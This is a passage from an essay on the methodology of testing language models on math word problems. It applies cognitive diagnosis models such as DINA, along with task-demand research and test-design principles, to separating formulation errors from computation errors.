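All of these calculations assume strict conjunction, which the real scores violate. Language models solve some problems whose formulation they apparently got wrong, and fail some where they seem to have both skills. Educational testing has a standard statistical model for such exceptions, DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"). *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) credits it to Junker and Sijtsma (2001), while *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) also credits a 1984 paper by Haertel.

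DINA keeps the idea that a problem requires every relevant skill, but adds two kinds of exception. Let ξ be 1 if the solver has all the skills that a problem needs, and 0 if any is missing. Then

P(correct) = (1 − s)^ξ × g^(1 − ξ)

The slip rate s is the probability that a solver with all the skills still gets the problem wrong. The guess rate g is the probability that a solver who lacks at least one skill gets it right. Because ξ is either 0 or 1, the formula gives 1 − s for a solver with all the skills and g for anyone else. Strict conjunction is the special case where s and g are both zero.

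A Q-matrix is a table of the skills each test item needs. Weng's story needs both formulation and computation, the bare calculation 12 × (50/60) needs only computation, and the letter formula needs only formulation. If a test contained only ordinary word problems, every item would need both skills. DINA would then predict the same results for a solver who lacks formulation and one who lacks computation, so no number of final answers could distinguish them. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) addresses this kind of ambiguity.

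DINA needs a change to suit language models because it treats a student as having either mastered a skill or not. A model that formulates 60% of problems correctly fits neither description. A researcher who has tested the stages separately can instead set ξ to 1 for each problem on which the model passed both tests, and to 0 for the rest. The researcher can then find the slip and guess rates by counting.

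Suppose the imaginary model attempts 1,000 problems, and each problem comes as a story, a formula task and a bare calculation:

| Result on the separate tests | Problems | Story solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula and calculation both right | 180 | 150 | 83% |
| Only the formula right | 420 | 25 | 6% |
| Only the calculation right | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Neither right | 280 | 4 | 1% |

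The model fails 30 of the 180 stories for which it passed both tests, so s is about 17%. It solves 41 of the other 820, so g is 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.83 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.82, or about 19%.

The slip rate is especially informative for direct answers, because a model may be able to write the formula and do the calculation separately but not do both in one pass. On those problems, neither stage is the bottleneck, and perfecting either one might not help. The studies so far can't show how often this happens, because they report a total for each task and not which problems the model got right on every task.

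A high guess rate usually means the test is flawed. For example, Llama 8B solved more GSM8K problems with written steps than it could formulate in letters. Even if it never slipped or miscalculated, it would need a guess rate of 39% to score that high. That rate is too high to be luck and reflects how strict the letter task is.

Cao and colleagues' formulation test has a similar problem. When formulation is treated as the only skill, GPT-5's slip rate on the AIME stories is 18%, which includes every reasoning failure after a correct formulation. Its guess rate is 60%, which is implausibly high.

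*Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* notes that researchers who use DINA usually assume 1 − s is greater than g, meaning that solvers with the skills do better than those without. Qwen3-32B barely meets this condition on the 2024 AIME stories, since its published scores imply a solve rate of about 63% whether or not its formulation passed.

DINA also gives a solver who lacks one skill the same chance of success as one who has no skills. That would be wrong for Koedinger and Nathan's algebra students, many of whom solved stories without the equation. A more general version, G-DINA, lets each skill and each combination of skills have its own effect. In the imaginary results above, this means using all four rows instead of combining the last three. If the model solved many stories for which it got only the calculation right, the formula test would be too strict. If it solved many for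 which it got only the formula right, the problem would more likely be the calculation test.

Physics teachers already have a test that reports such figures. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) estimates slip and guess rates for every question and gives a separate figure that flags questions weak students answer correctly unusually often. A similar figure could help find problems that language models have memorized.

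With real models, the rates can be hard to estimate without separate scores for each stage. The researcher then has to infer the skills from the answers, and different combinations of slips, guesses and skills may predict exactly the same answers. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) works out when the data can single out one combination. Testing the stages directly avoids much of this problem, although the results still depend on how good those tests are.

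### What a test demands besides the ability it measures

Psychologists call the ability that a test is supposed to measure its *construct*, and a test is valid if it measures only that construct. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea of *task demands* from research on children to language models. A task demand is a feature that makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a young child may fail a question about numbers because the wording is confusing or there is too much to remember.

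Whether a difficulty counts as a task demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank give the example of an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. If the test is meant to measure formulation, working from the story is the skill being tested and the arithmetic is the added demand.

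Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on a more demanding and a less demanding version of each task. One task used trick questions. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much does the coat cost? The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The model had to write an answer in the more demanding version, while in the other Hu and Frank only checked whether it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3.

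On these questions, the small models gave slightly higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but even higher probability to other answers. The written answers alone would not have shown the difference between the first two. That difference is weak evidence of ability, though, because choosing at random between two options gives the correct answer half the time.

Across the four kinds of task, models generally scored higher on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The link between gap and model size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. In one model tracked through its training, abilities also appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

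The formulation tests in this field make several such demands. Cheng and colleagues' letter task requires a single expression for the whole problem, Sprague and colleagues' interpreter requires working Python, and Chung and Toshniwal's program requires consistent names. If these demands also affect small models most, the tests will understate small models' formulation ability the most. Cao and colleagues found that formulation accuracy rose from 42.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Part of that increase may come from larger models being better at writing an abstract summary that satisfies the judge.

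Reducing a test's demands isn't always right, because some of them are part of what it is meant to measure. Calais and colleagues' equations remove both the reading and the choice of a mathematical method. A researcher who wants to measure reading alone should keep that choice in both versions, but one who wants to measure formulation as a whole should remove it, as the equations do.

Evidence-centered design, a method from educational testing, is meant to settle such questions in advance. The designer states the claim that the test should support, then decides what behavior would be evidence for it, before writing any items. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for language benchmarks, and Cheng and colleagues cite it when they object to reducing performance to a single metric. For word problems, the claim that a model can identify the right relation when it answers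 at once differs from the claim that it can write that relation as one algebraic expression. Cheng and colleagues' letter task is better evidence for the second claim.

The choice of problems also limits what a test can show about formulation. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* separates standard problems, which a solver can translate directly into arithmetic, from those that also require thinking about the real situation. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and o3 were nearly perfect on standard problems. On a selection from the international PISA tests, where 15-year-olds average 41%, o3 solved every problem. The models did worse on problems that need real-world judgment. A high formulation score on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that a model can formulate problems of that kind.

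### Rules for a sound test

The problems above suggest seven rules for a study that wants to find the bottleneck.

1. Use the same items for every task. Each problem should have a story, a formula task and a bare calculation, with the same numbers in all of them. The calculation must not include any result that the story leaves to the solver, as some of Calais and colleagues' equations did.

2. Give every task an equal token budget, so that the formula task doesn't get extra forward passes. One solution is to offer four formulas labeled A to D and ask for the letter, and to do the same with four numbers for the story and the calculation. Each answer then takes one pass. The wrong options should come from common mistakes, such as 12 × 50 for Weng's pay, and the guess rate has to allow for the 25% that chance alone would give.

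Researchers should also check that the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Sprague and colleagues recorded where the answer appeared in each output to confirm that direct answers came early. They also point out that a fair comparison with written steps would match the total computation, for example by combining answers to several prompts. Combining answers would equalize the amount of computation but not its depth.

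3. Vary one thing at a time. To find out whether written steps or difficult text explains the different verdicts, a researcher could take one model and one set of calculations, write an easy and a difficult story for each, and test both with and without written steps. Qu and Gomes did something close to this by adding misleading clauses to problems, but they didn't score formulation and computation separately on each item.

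4. Score the tasks jointly for each item. The published totals should include a table like the one for the imaginary model, with the number of problems in each combination of results. This requires no additional model runs. Cheng and colleagues, for example, already had each model attempt all four versions of every problem.

5. Test whether the stages are independent. Multiply the two stage scores and compare the product with the share of problems on which the model passed both tests. Then repeat this within groups of similar difficulty. Suppose a model formulates 80% of easy problems and computes 50%, but manages only 40% and 10% on hard ones. If the stages are independent within each group, it passes both tests on 40% of the easy problems and 4% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 22%, although the overall scores of 60% and 30% predict 18%. The extra 4 points come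 entirely from mixing easy and hard problems.

This comparison needs enough problems to distinguish a real difference from chance. With the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, so a difference of 4 points would be clear. With the 30 problems of one AIME set, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the same difference could easily be due to chance.

6. Report headroom. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when the starting scores differ. Hu and Frank compared their tests using log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which reduces this problem. On that basis, written steps still helped Llama 8B much more with final answers than with letter formulas. They multiplied its odds of a right answer by about 17 in Kurtulush's test, and its odds of a right formula by about 1.6 in Cheng and colleagues'. This adjustment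 doesn't correct for a formula test that is too strict.

7. Check the judge, or do without one. A program can compare two formulas by substituting several sets of random numbers, as Gaur and Saunshi did. If only a judge model will do, the researchers should report separately how often it accepts wrong formulas and how often it rejects right ones. With a for the rate of wrong acceptances and r for the rate of wrong rejections, the corrected score is

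   F = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − r)

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong formulas and rejects 2% of right ones, an observed score of 45.7% corresponds to a true score of about 40.6%. This correction requires both error rates, which can't be recovered from a single agreement figure, and a sample large enough to estimate them. Cheng and colleagues' judge agreed with them on 94% of 120 outputs, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 88% to 97%.
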